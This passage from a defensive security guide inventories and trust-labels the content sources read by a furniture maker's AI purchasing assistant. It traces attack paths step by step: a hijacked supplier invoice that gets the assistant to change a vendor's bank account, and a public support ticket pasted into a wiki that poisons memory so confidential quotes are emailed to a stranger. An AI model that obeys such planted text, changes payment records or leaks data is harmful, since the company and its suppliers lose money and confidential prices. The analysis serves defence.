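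| Courier's tool descriptions | IT read them once, on connection | Hash of the descriptions in each session | Every distinct version; the version each session used |
| Memory | None | Hash of each note | Notes for one year; the session that wrote each note |

Two more fields in the record list the AI systems that read each source and the actions its content can reach. Only the purchasing assistant reads these sources, except for the wiki, which a staff helpdesk assistant also reads. The reachable actions are the same in all eight rows because everything the purchasing assistant reads goes into a context from which it can use all of its tools. Later analysis of the paths from source to action may rule out some of these actions, but an inventory should start by assuming that every path is open.

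People outside the company can influence at least seven of the eight sources. What they write can also reach the eighth, the wiki, because an employee can paste a supplier's message into a page as easily as a clerk can copy bank details into the database.

The assistant can write to the vendor records and to its memory, and nobody reviews what it writes. It could therefore copy a false bank account number from an email into the vendor records, then read it the next day as an entry in the company's own database. The change history would list the assistant as the author, so the company also has to log what the assistant read before it made the change.

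### Sources that nobody can list in full

The inventory lists the open web and the shared mailbox as sources, but not their individual pages or emails. For such sources, a company can record the channel and its rules in advance, then log each item as the assistant reads it.

For web search, the rules would cover which search service the assistant uses, how many results it may open, whether it may follow links or download files, which sites are off limits, and whether it is logged in to anything while it browses. The company controls these decisions, so a reviewer can check them before the assistant goes into use.

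The log then needs an entry for every page the assistant reads, with the address it requested, the address it ended up at, the time, the session, the search or link that led there, and a hash of the text. A copy of the text as the model received it is also worth keeping, because a hash can only confirm whether two versions match. After AIR replaced the page behind its test skill, anyone who visited the address saw something different from what earlier agents had read.

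Several newer proposals separate what an agent could use from what it did use. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) places models, tools, prompts and long-term memory in one layer of its inventory and the events of each run in another. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a bill of materials for a single run that lists which skills the agent could see, which it activated and which it excluded. Version 2.0 of CycloneDX, announced for autumn 2026, is meant to record both the declared and observed behaviour of an agent.

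Listing an open channel, such as the web, in an inventory cannot rule out exposure the way a good SBOM can. If a security firm reports a hostile web page, the furniture maker's inventory shows only that the assistant could have read it. The log can show whether the assistant did read it, in which sessions, and which notes it saved during them. The log helps with cleanup but does not prevent the first attack.

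Such a log need not take much storage. If the assistant handles 200 requests a day and reads ten items for each, the log gains 730,000 entries a year. At ten kilobytes of text per item, a year of copies takes about 7.3 gigabytes. Confidentiality is a bigger concern, because the copies may contain personal data and suppliers' prices, which could make the log worth stealing. The furniture maker deletes its copies of web pages after 90 days, but it could keep the addresses and hashes for longer so that it can still check whether the assistant opened a certain address.

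### Finding sources that nobody listed

An inventory covers only the sources known to the people who made it, so it can look complete when sources are missing. Even for ordinary software, the 2026 guidance has no test for missing components, as TechInformed's headline points out. CISA leaves completeness outside the minimum elements, but suggests that organisations use other tools, such as programs that analyse finished software, to look for components that an SBOM omits.

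One place to look for content sources is the agent's source code. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe AgentFlow, a program that reads an agent's code and maps its models, prompts, tools and memory, and the links between them. They compared it with three existing inventory generators on the same 100 projects. Trusera's generator listed 3,615 components, Drako's 971 and Cisco's 141. Trusera's list was the longest but not the most useful, because it consisted mostly of models and software packages and contained no agents, prompts, tools or memory. Of the three, only Cisco's generator linked any agents to their parts, and all 20 of its links were to models. AgentFlow found 2,295 components and 1,008 links, though it failed on two of the projects.

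Wang and colleagues designed both AgentFlow and the categories in the comparison, so the ranking deserves some caution. The differences between the three existing tools are harder to dismiss. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, note that conventional SBOM generators also often produce different lists from the same input. A company that relies on one generator may assume that the sources it missed don't exist.

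Reading code also has limits that no generator can remove. AgentFlow works on Python programs that use one of five common frameworks, and does not cover finished products such as Claude Code. Wang and colleagues used it to look for dangerous paths from prompts to tools, then checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had given no warning. They found nine risks it had missed, mostly because of custom code and tools attached while the program was running. Reading code cannot show what someone will later add to the purchasing assistant's skills folder.

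The furniture maker can cover some of these blind spots by checking what enters the model's context. The application assembles that context, so it can label each piece of text with its source, and the company can then look for sources missing from the inventory. It might find that the assistant loads an instruction file from a shared folder, or that it opens a page through a link in the quote-comparison skill rather than through a search. This check reveals a source only after the assistant has used it, so it works best during a trial period in which the assistant cannot send email or schedule payments.

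Staff can identify some sources that the code and the log don't make obvious. A purchasing clerk, for example, may know that colleagues forward messages from their personal inboxes to the shared mailbox.

### Keeping the inventory up to date

An inventory of eight sources with nine fields each has 72 entries for one assistant, and some of those entries change often. Nathanson and colleagues concluded from their first pilot that filling in an AIBOM by hand was unsustainable at scale. Their schema had ten categories of information about each model, so a nine-field record should be easier to maintain. But a company with hundreds of sources would soon have the same difficulty.

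Automation should help with a content inventory, but nobody has measured how much. Radanliev and colleagues report that automating their AIBOM process cut manual oversight by 63%. They tested it in a simulated research environment, mainly on a cancer-prediction model, and their software tracked packages and models, not documents. *Harnessing Agent Skills* warns that linking records from different systems into an accurate account of each run adds overhead.

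For the furniture maker, software can supply the hashes, versions, update times and logs, and it can read the direct writers from each system's access list. People still have to name an owner, describe the review and work out who can write indirectly, but they need to repeat this only when something relevant changes. OWASP's draft calls for an update whenever a tool, tool server, knowledge source, memory or model is added, removed or changes its capabilities. A content inventory should also be updated when there is a change in who can write to a source. For example, opening the wiki to a new group of contractors gives more people a way to influence the assistant, even though it changes no software and adds no source.

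Keeping one record per source, instead of one per assistant, also saves work. The helpdesk and purchasing assistants read the same wiki, so a single record can list its owner, writers and review history for both, with only the reachable actions listed separately. If the company later finds a hostile page on the wiki, it can see from the record that it has two assistants to check.

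## Classifying sources by who can change them

The furniture maker knows from its inventory who can write to each of its purchasing assistant's sources. It can give each source a *trust label*, which records how far the source may influence the system. The basic rule is that a source is no more trusted than the least trusted party who can put content into it without review.

If 200 careful employees and one stranger can edit a page, the page gets the stranger's label, because the assistant can't reliably tell who wrote a given sentence and an attacker will use any access available. The event-stream package had an honest author, but once right9ctrl could publish new versions, the package deserved only as much trust as right9ctrl did.

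The words "without review" matter too, because anyone can propose a change to many open-source projects, but a maintainer has to accept it. The label then depends on the maintainers, provided they actually check what they accept.

### Biba's integrity model

The rule derives from a model in Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security had until then concentrated on secrecy, which concerns who may read information, while Biba's model addressed integrity, or who may change it.

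One of the report's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs use it, and logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so it should be "observable by everyone" and "modifiable by no one". No secrecy level achieves both. Under the usual secrecy rules, a program may read data at its own level or below and write data at its own level or above, so secrets never move to a lower level. Marking the database as secret would therefore hide it from ordinary programs but still let them corrupt it.

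Biba's *strict integrity policy* reverses both rules. A program may read only data at its own integrity level or above and change only data at its own level or below, which keeps bad data from moving to a higher level.

The report also distinguishes direct sabotage, which it compares to an assault with a knife, from indirect sabotage, which it compares to poisoning someone's food. A planted web page is indirect sabotage, since its author never touches the assistant or the company's database. To block indirect sabotage, defenders need to know where information originally came from and what path it took, so the inventory lists indirect writers.

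Strict integrity would stop the purchasing assistant from reading suppliers' emails, which is much of its job. Biba's *low-water mark* policy fits an AI agent better. A program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. Biba calls this "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose the right to change files it needs and cannot regain it without restarting.

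A high integrity label on a database entry means only that nobody less trusted could have changed it. The entry can still be false, since an honest employee can enter the wrong price in a well-protected database.

### How labels combine

Recent work on AI agents often uses two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) orders them as T ⊑ U, which puts U above T. Trusted material may flow into an untrusted place, but not the other way round. Biba put the most trusted level at the top and took the minimum, which gives the same results.

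Anything that the assistant derives from several inputs takes the highest of their labels, meaning the least trusted. The symbol ⊔, called a *join*, stands for this operation:

T ⊔ T = T  
T ⊔ U = U  
U ⊔ U = U

Suppose the assistant drafts a payment from an approved purchase order (T), the company's payment rules (T) and a supplier's PDF (U). The draft's label is

T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U.

Adding ten more trusted documents would not change the result. The draft is labeled U even if the supplier was honest, because the label records who could have influenced the draft.

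Two labels are rather coarse for a company, since a contracted supplier and an anonymous blogger would both be U. Four labels separate them.

| Label | Who can add content without review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Nobody; a responsible employee approves every change | The approved purchasing policy |
| Staff | Any employee with access | An internal project page |
| Known outsider | A person or company whose identity the organisation has checked | An invoice from a contracted supplier |
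| Anyone | Strangers | A page from a web search |

The order is Organisation ⊑ Staff ⊑ Known outsider ⊑ Anyone, and the combining rule stays the same. A summary of a project page and an invoice gets

Staff ⊔ Known outsider = Known outsider.

If the assistant also used one web page, the summary drops to Anyone.

A "known" supplier has to be more than an account name. Jia Tan had a name, two years of useful work and valid signatures. A supplier with a contract, a registered address and a payment history is easier to hold to account, which gives it a reason to behave well but doesn't guarantee that it will.

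A single scale also loses some information. Two suppliers share the label Known outsider, although neither should be able to change the other's bank details. Biba's model handles this with compartments for areas of work, such as logistics or budget control. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who could have written an item. If A, B and C can write one document and B, C and D can write another, all four could have contributed to a text that combines the two. (If the labels listed permitted readers instead, to protect secrecy, only B and C could read the combined text.) Lists of writers are more precise than levels but soon become long. The furniture maker can use the four labels for everyday decisions and keep the full list of writers in its inventory.

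### Permission to inform and permission to instruct

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that fetches an invoice from a company called Acme on Monday and saves the details. The invoice contains a hostile instruction and an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Even if the agent ignores the instruction and follows the user's intended plan exactly, the money goes to the attacker.

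A label should therefore state separately whether a source may *instruct*, which means affecting which steps the assistant takes, and whether it may *inform*, which means supplying facts for steps that someone else has chosen. For example, a supplier's invoice may be good evidence of the amount due and still have no authority to make the assistant skip an approval.

Permission to inform should also specify which facts it covers. The same invoice is poor evidence that the supplier has changed banks, because a fraudster posing as the supplier would make that claim.

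Permission to instruct can't depend on how a text reads, because an attacker can put the heading "Company policy" on anything. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that software outside the model must decide what counts as a command, using the authenticated channel through which the text arrived. Developers can also train models to give more weight to marked instructions, but the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this reduces the risk of injection without eliminating it.

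Another survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), points out that agents often have to follow configuration files they find while working. In Costa and colleagues' tests, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and their policy blocked most of those tasks because reading the file made the agent's context untrusted. A user can reasonably authorize an agent to follow one file for one task. But everyone who can edit that file can then instruct the agent, so the user should know the file's label first.

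### Sources that are hard to label

Suppose a staff wiki automatically copies in support tickets from the public. Anyone who submits a ticket can write to the wiki without review, so the whole wiki's classification drops to Anyone, even though only employees can log in. Keeping the imported tickets in a separate collection would avoid this.

Copying by hand is harder to classify. An employee could paste a stranger's text into almost any internal document, so counting that possibility would label nearly all of them Anyone. A workable compromise is to count only copying that is part of somebody's job, such as entering suppliers' details from emails. Occasional pasting remains a risk, and pasted text should keep its original label whenever the company knows where it came from.

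A reputable website with user comments raises the opposite problem, because its reputation reflects its operator, not the people who comment. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, consider a shop whose pages mix the operator's product details with customers' reviews. A hostile review could trigger a purchase by an agent that trusts the whole site, while an agent that trusts none of it needs the user to approve every consequential action there. They propose that operators label the parts of each page, since only the operator knows for certain who wrote what.

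That solution depends on the operator labelling carefully and on the user's list of trusted sites. On a trusted site, the system trusts any part without a label, so it would treat comments in a new box that the operator forgot to label as the operator's own text. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) starts from the safer assumption that an attacker may control every input that nobody has declared trusted. For the furniture maker, a site that doesn't separate its comments should get the label Anyone.

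With email, a company may be able to verify the sender but not the contents. Mail servers can use DMARC, a standard for authenticating email, to check that a message comes from the domain in its sender address. This does not show that the body is true, or even that the sender wrote all of it, since people forward and quote other people's messages. An attacker can also register a domain that resembles a supplier's and send messages that pass the check. The furniture maker should therefore label a message Known outsider only if the verified address is on its list of suppliers, and should leave forwarded text labeled Anyone.

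Anything a thief writes from a stolen staff account gets the label Staff, because the system can check the account but not who is using it. Biba's report describes a related weakness in access lists. On the system it covers, anyone who could change a folder could also give themselves access to the files inside, so a list of current writers left out people who could easily become writers. For an AI system, those people might be administrators or whoever can reset a password. Requiring approval from a second account makes a single stolen account less useful. After discovering a theft, the company should lower the label of everything written from the account since the theft, which it can do only if it has kept a record of what was written from each account and when.

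A source can also change owner while its name stays the same, as happened with the abandoned web addresses that AIR registered. So a label should record who owned the source when somebody assessed it. If the owner changes, the source should drop to Anyone until somebody assesses the new owner. Copies the company saved before the change can keep their label as long as their hashes still match.

### Labels on sources, items and fields

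Many of these cases are hard because one label covers content from several writers. Costa and colleagues let a label cover everything a tool returns, one item, or a single field. The choices for the furniture maker's mailbox would look like this.

| What gets the label | Result for the shared mailbox | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | Anyone | A regular supplier's message ranks with spam |
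| Each message | Known outsider for verified suppliers, Anyone for the rest | Forwarded text can get the sender's label |
| Each field | Organisation for the arrival time added by the company's own server; separate labels for the sender, subject and body | The software must keep the fields apart |

A more detailed classification is useful only if the software can act on it. Biba warns that a system cannot enforce rules about parts of a file if it controls access only to the whole file. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) label network data by the server it comes from, so everything from GitHub gets the same label, whether a file belongs to a company's own project or a stranger's. They note that servers could supply finer labels themselves.

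Field labels also have to stay outside the text the model reads. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models can mistake text in an untrusted field, such as an email's body, for a trusted field, such as its sender. The application should therefore look up the sender directly rather than rely on the model to identify the sender.

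A small company can begin with one label per source. It needs labels on individual items where a source has very different writers, and labels on individual fields where a consequential action depends on one value, such as a bank account number.

### Raising a label by endorsement

Combining items can lower the label's level of trust but never raise it, so an assistant that reads widely will soon work almost entirely with material labelled Anyone. When Girrens and Wang strictly enforced integrity labels on a standard set of agent tasks, the completion rate fell from 53% to 29%, mainly because legitimate tasks often need outside data to affect an action.

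*Endorsement* is a deliberate, recorded step that raises an item's trust label after a check. The record should identify who or what did the check, the exact version checked, and the use the endorsement covers. If the record omits the version, somebody could change the item afterwards and it would keep the higher label.

Human review is the most flexible check, since a person can judge whether a request makes sense. But Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve about 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most of those prompts may well have been harmless, so the figure isn't an error rate, but a reviewer who almost always approves is unlikely to catch the rare bad case. A page may also contain hidden text that the model reads but the reviewer can't see.

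A company can use a second model as the reviewer, as Hempel and colleagues do by default. They assume their reviewer means well but can be wrong, because hostile content can persuade it too. They limit the damage by letting it decide only the cases their written policy leaves open.

The application can also parse content into a narrow type, such as a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that checks emails for meeting requests. A separate model with no tools reads the emails and may answer only yes or no, so the main agent receives one bit of information. A date within the coming year carries about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), which is also too little to hold an instruction to forward the mailbox.

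Narrow types mostly prevent an attacker from giving the agent instructions, but the attacker can still supply false information. For example, a fraudster's 18-digit bank account number fits the required format as well as the supplier's does. Zverev and colleagues tested a defence called UCM, which passes untrusted content to the agent only as constrained values, such as whole numbers or choices from a list. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the agent's model, because false values could influence what the agent did. The test assumed a worst-case attacker who controls the output of any model that reads hostile content, so these figures are not estimates of everyday risk.

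Checking an item against an independent record can catch a false value that has the right format. The furniture maker might compare an invoice's amount with the purchase order, or its account number with the one in the vendor records. The check fails if the same person could influence both the item and the record. If the assistant has already copied a fraudster's account number from an email into the vendor records, the fraudster's invoice will match. Calling the vendor to confirm the account number has the same weakness if the phone number comes from the suspicious email.

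The label after such a check should be no more trusted than the record used for comparison. It should cover only the fields that somebody compared, because a correct amount doesn't show that the bank account is correct.

### The purchasing assistant's labels

We can label the eight sources using the access and reviews listed in the inventory. The assistant takes direction from the company's standing instructions and the employee using it, so most sources need permission only to inform it.

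| Source | Label | May inform about | May instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor records | Anyone | Names and prices; bank details only after a separate check | No |
| Shared mailbox | Anyone; Known outsider for messages from verified suppliers | What the sender offers or requests | No |
| Supplier invoices | Known outsider | Amount, invoice number and due date | No |
| Staff wiki | Known outsider | Company procedures and contacts | No |
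| Web search | Anyone | Public information about products and suppliers | No |
| Quote-comparison skill | Organisation for the files IT reviewed; Anyone for linked pages | How to compare quotes | Reviewed files only, and only for comparing quotes |
| Courier's tool descriptions | Organisation for the version IT read; Known outsider for any other | How delivery tracking works | Reviewed version only, and only for tracking deliveries |
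| Memory | Anyone, unless the log supports a better label for a note | Preferences and earlier work | No |

Web search and the mailbox are easy to classify because strangers can put content in both. Invoices are safer because only suppliers with an account can upload them. Somebody could steal an account, so the company should still compare each invoice amount with the purchase order.

The wiki would be labelled Staff if only employees could edit it, but contractors can edit it too, and nobody reviews their changes. This is a problem because the wiki contains the purchasing rules the assistant is supposed to follow. The company should move those rules to a locked page where the head of purchasing approves every edit. That page could then have the label Organisation and permission to instruct.

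The skill comes from a public registry, where an author's name proves little, so without a review it would be classed as Anyone. IT's review of the files, together with the folder's hash, counts as an endorsement of that version. It doesn't cover the pages the skill links to, which can change after the review, as they did with AIR's test skill.

The courier is a known company, but IT has read only one version of its tool descriptions. If the hash in a session's log doesn't match that version's, the AI system should stop following instructions in the descriptions until someone has read the new version.

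Memory gets the label Anyone because the assistant can save a note after reading a stranger's email. The session logs allow a narrower label for some notes. For example, a note from a session that involved only an invoice and a wiki page would be labeled Known outsider.

The vendor records get the same label as the open web, even though they are in an internal finance database, because the assistant reads email from anyone and nobody reviews the changes it makes. Extending the staff approval rule for bank details to all the assistant's changes would close that route, but somebody would also have to check the changes it has already made. Bank details could then rise to Organisation if the approver calls the supplier on a number the company already had. Prices that clerks copy from suppliers' emails would rise only to Known outsider, and only if the clerks use verified messages.

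## Tracing a source to the actions it can influence

The trust label on the furniture maker's mailbox records that strangers can write to it, but not what they could achieve through the purchasing assistant. The inventory rests on the assumption that every source can reach every action. *Threat modelling* replaces that assumption with specific routes and harms. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, bases threat modelling on four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough.

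### The procedure

For content sources, those questions become seven steps.

1. Draw the data flows. Put every source, every place where the system saves text and every tool on one diagram, with an arrow wherever text can pass between them. Include the arrows where a person does the copying.
2. Mark who can write to each source, directly or indirectly.
3. List the consequential actions, meaning those whose misuse would cause harm.
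4. Trace every path from a source to one of those actions.
5. State the harm at the end of each path.
6. Choose where to break the path.
7. Decide which changes will trigger a review.

The furniture maker's inventory covers most of steps 1 and 2. For step 3, the purchasing assistant can search, draft replies, send email, edit vendor records, schedule payments by creating payment requests, and save notes to its memory.

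| Action | How an attacker could misuse it | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Put confidential text into a web address that the assistant then opens | Yes, on the open web |
| Draft a reply | Have a person send a false statement | Only if staff send drafts without reading them, or the draft can load outside images |
| Send email | Send confidential data out, or deceive a supplier in the company's name | Yes |
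| Edit a vendor record | Replace a bank account number | Yes |
| Create a payment request | Pay the wrong party or the wrong amount | Yes |
| Save a note | Keep hostile text for later sessions | Yes, because it can lead to any of the others |

Drafting can leak data before anyone approves the draft. The draft can contain a link to an image on an attacker's server, with stolen data in the address, and a program that loads images automatically would then send that data to the server. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language model applications covers this kind of leak, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

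Eight sources and six actions give 48 combinations, before counting routes that pass through a second source, so it is easier to start from an action and work backwards. If the action is editing a vendor record, the analyst lists the text that could be in the model's context when the assistant makes the edit, then identifies who or what wrote it. If a person or an outside company wrote the text, the path ends there. If it came from another store of text, such as the wiki, the analyst asks who or what wrote to that store. The assistant both reads and writes its memory, so the trace could loop forever, but visiting each store once is enough to find everyone who can influence the action.

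Dehghantanha draws such paths as a *causal threat graph*. Each arrow is labelled with the technique the attacker uses and any conditions it needs to work, and the diagram marks the arrows where a defence could interrupt the attack. Writing down the conditions is useful because a colleague can then check whether each one holds.

The harm should be described equally specifically, as "we pay a thief $12,000 a month until the supplier complains" rather than "data poisoning", so that a finance director can work out how much to spend on preventing it.

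### From an invoice to a changed bank account

Suppose a fraudster steals the password to a timber supplier's upload account and uploads a PDF that looks like the supplier's usual invoice. The invoice is for a genuine $12,000 order, but it has a new bank account number and a request to update the company's records before paying.

| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The fraudster uploads the PDF | They control a supplier's account |
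| The application extracts the text and gives it to the model | The malware filter passes the file, which contains no malware |
| The assistant changes the account number in the vendor record | It obeys the request, or treats the new number as a routine correction |
| The assistant creates a payment request | The amount matches the purchase order, and the account matches the vendor record |
| Finance pays the fraudster | Nobody asks the supplier whether it has changed banks |

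Keeping vendor records up to date is part of the assistant's job, so this path can succeed without prompt injection. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, by the payment security company Eftsure, calls an agent with this power a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. In a workshop exercise by Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026), an agent approves a $50,000 invoice because the invoice's description includes a claim that the chief financial officer has already approved it.

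The false number stays in the vendor record, so the payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice also goes to the fraudster. If the supplier bills the same amount every month and complains after the third missing payment, the furniture maker has lost $36,000.

This path can be broken at several points, which differ in how many other paths they close. A stronger login for suppliers would stop this fraudster but not one who emails the same request to the shared mailbox. Screening the PDFs for suspicious wording would probably fail, because honest suppliers also change banks and use much the same wording. Requiring a second person to approve the assistant's changes to bank details, as the company already does for changes made by staff, would close the path from all eight sources.

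Approval works only if the approver sees the right information. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an assistant that tells a finance employee a payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory has influenced the verification, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The furniture maker's approver should therefore see the old number, the new number and the original PDF rather than the assistant's explanation, and should still call the supplier to confirm.

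### From a public ticket to an email

Suppose the furniture maker also takes support tickets from customers through a public form. Someone reports a faulty hinge and adds that all quotes for replacement hinges must be copied to an address that looks like the company's parts desk address. A helpdesk employee pastes the whole ticket into the wiki page on hinge faults.

The wiki's search index picks up the page that night. A week later, a buyer asks the purchasing assistant about the hinges. The assistant retrieves the passage, answers the question correctly, and saves a note that the parts desk gets a copy of hinge quotes. A month after that, a different buyer asks it to email three suppliers' quotes to the workshop manager. The assistant finds the note and adds the address, so a stranger receives the suppliers' confidential prices.

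Even if the employee has since tidied up the wiki page, the note remains unchanged. The company's logs connect the email to the note, the note to the session that wrote it, and that session to the wiki passage. The wiki's history identifies the employee who pasted the text, but no record links the text to the form unless the employee also pasted the ticket number.

Tracing the path also shows that the wiki is mislabeled. If the helpdesk copies tickets into it as part of the job, its label should be Anyone rather than Known outsider.

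The furniture maker could keep tickets in a separate collection, which would protect the wiki but leave other ways into memory. It could require approval for any note that contains an email address. Or it could let the assistant send email only to staff and verified suppliers unless somebody approves the recipient. This last option is the closest to the harm and covers every source, but a verified supplier might have planted the text to see its competitors' prices. That risk is too serious for price lists, so the company should restrict the notes as well.

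Both paths depend on how people work, so the threat model needs a review when the helpdesk begins pasting tickets or finance stops calling suppliers. No software will report those changes, so the managers of the two teams have to. The threat model also needs a review when the assistant gets a new tool or a higher payment limit, or when another system starts reading the assistant's memory. These reviews are in addition to the inventory updates the company already makes when a source, its writers or the model changes.

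### Where STRIDE fits and where it doesn't

Many security teams already use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. The initials stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Analysts usually check each part of a data flow diagram for all six.

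| Category | Invoice path | Ticket path |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Good fit: the fraudster poses as the supplier | Partial: the text poses as company policy, but nobody logs in under a false name |
| Tampering | Partial: the record becomes false through a change the assistant has permission to make | Partial: the same applies to the memory |
| Repudiation | Good fit: the change history names only the assistant | Good fit: the wiki history names only the employee |
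| Information disclosure | No fit | Good fit: a stranger gets the prices |
| Denial of service | Poor: the supplier goes unpaid, but every system keeps running | No fit |
| Elevation of privilege | Partial: the fraudster changes a record they cannot open, but no account gains any permissions | Partial: the ticket's author chooses who receives an email |

STRIDE is still useful here. When its categories fit only partly, it is usually because each component does what its permissions allow. The upload page accepts a file from a valid account, and the database accepts a change from an authorised program. An analyst who checks the components one at a time could pass them all. Going through the categories again for each complete path should catch more.

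False information is a harder problem. If the real timber supplier promises a delivery date it knows it can't meet, it hasn't impersonated anyone or altered anyone else's data, but the assistant may still place an order based on that date. The furniture maker could add a seventh question for every source, asking what happens if the information is untrue. OWASP notes more broadly that methods like STRIDE grew out of conventional software flaws and need to be extended or mapped to AI.

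### One path under several headings

Newer frameworks are designed for AI, but they divide the subject along different lines.

| Framework | How it divides threats | Where the ticket path would probably go |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system, including models, data operations and agent frameworks | Data operations and agent frameworks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and the techniques that serve them | A chain of techniques: indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and data theft through a tool |
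| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Attackers' goals and capabilities | Indirect prompt injection, with a breach of privacy as the goal |
| OWASP's list for language model applications, 2026 | Ten ranked risks | Prompt injection |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications, December 2025 | Ten risks specific to agents | Memory and context poisoning |

MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is the closest to a full method. OWASP describes it as an extension of STRIDE for agents and recommends that practitioners consider it. OWASP did not base its own guide on MAESTRO, partly because formal methods can put newcomers off and partly because MAESTRO also covers ordinary machine learning and application threats.

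ATLAS is more useful for describing an attack step by step, in terms that other companies' security teams will recognise. The NIST taxonomy comes closest to addressing who can write to a source, because its list of attacker capabilities includes control over resources that a model takes in during use, such as documents and web pages. Neither covers how content moves within a particular company, such as the furniture maker's helpdesk pasting tickets into the wiki.

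The two OWASP lists overlap the most. According to Invicti, the OWASP (2026) list covers models used as application components, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools and memory. The purchasing assistant needs both. The 2026 list now puts text that persists in memory under prompt injection, its top entry, while the agentic list has a separate entry for memory poisoning. A poisoned search index could also go under the 2026 list's "vector and embedding weaknesses", and a hostile skill under "supply chain".

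Even a single list can put similar attacks in different categories. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists EchoLeak under goal hijacking, an exploit of a GitHub tool server under supply chain vulnerabilities, and an attack on Gemini's memory under memory poisoning. In all three, an attacker wrote some text and an agent acted on it. Sotiropoulos explains the GitHub case as tool output that suggested further steps, which the agent took for guidance. Almost the same description would fit the EchoLeak email. The list puts an invoice fraud in a fourth category, human manipulation, because an employee who trusts the assistant makes the transfer.

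These choices are reasonable, because a path has several steps and whoever classifies it has to pick the one that seems most important. But dividing the work by heading can leave gaps. If the purchasing department handles supply chain risk and the developers handle prompt injection, nobody may be responsible for a ticket pasted into a wiki. It is safer to trace the paths first, give each one an owner, and then add every heading that applies. The 2026 list has an appendix for adding headings, which Invicti says maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. They include ATLAS and the agentic list, but not MAESTRO or NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

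### Two quick screening rules

Tracing every path takes time, and a company with fifty agents will want to know where to begin. Two rules of thumb can help.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally at the same time. An attacker who can write content that such an agent reads can have it send them the private data. The purchasing assistant has all three, so it fails this test, and the ticket path shows why that combination is dangerous.

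But the rule is about data theft. If the furniture maker took away the assistant's email and web access, the trifecta would be gone, but the invoice path would still work because it only requires the assistant to change a number in the company's own database.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
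- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If the agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the company should use another reliable check. Changing a vendor record is a change of state, so the rule flags the invoice path even without email.

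Meta illustrates the options with an email assistant. It could read messages only from trusted senders (keeping B and C), work without any sensitive data (keeping A and C), or send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (keeping A and B). For the purchasing assistant, reading only trusted senders would mean ignoring new suppliers, and working without vendor data would leave it little to do. The remaining option is to require approval for its consequential actions, which is also the conclusion we reached by tracing the invoice path.

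In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram of the rule marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, even though this combination can do harm without any private data. For instance, an agent that tidies up a public product page could post a false recall notice. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism, and Meta relabelled the diagram.

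Memory creates a subtler gap, because the rule applies to one session at a time. The furniture maker could split the work between two kinds of session. The first reads the wiki and the mailbox but cannot send email or edit records. The second can do both but reads only vendor records and memory. If the company trusts memory and doesn't count saving a note as a change of state, each session has only two of the properties. The hostile ticket still gets through, because a note carries it from the first session to the second. A new session that reads memory is therefore not the fresh start that Meta treats it as. The company can close the gap by treating every note as untrusted unless the log shows otherwise.

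Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers or the agent's own mistakes, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Both rules are good for finding agents that need attention soon, but passing them is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

### Estimating how often an assistant meets hostile content

For a sense of scale, suppose that 0.1% of the items an assistant might read are hostile, and that each task reads 20 of them. If every item is an independent random draw, the chance that a task meets at least one hostile item is

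P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.0198.

That is about 2% of tasks, or 20 in every 1,000. A model that reads a hostile item may not follow its instructions. If the model followed them 3% of the time, which is close to OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Luna, fewer than one of those 20 tasks would go wrong on average.

The calculation is reasonable for pranks and other hostile text that nobody aimed at this company. It fails when an attacker writes text to match a particular question, because a retriever doesn't draw items at random.

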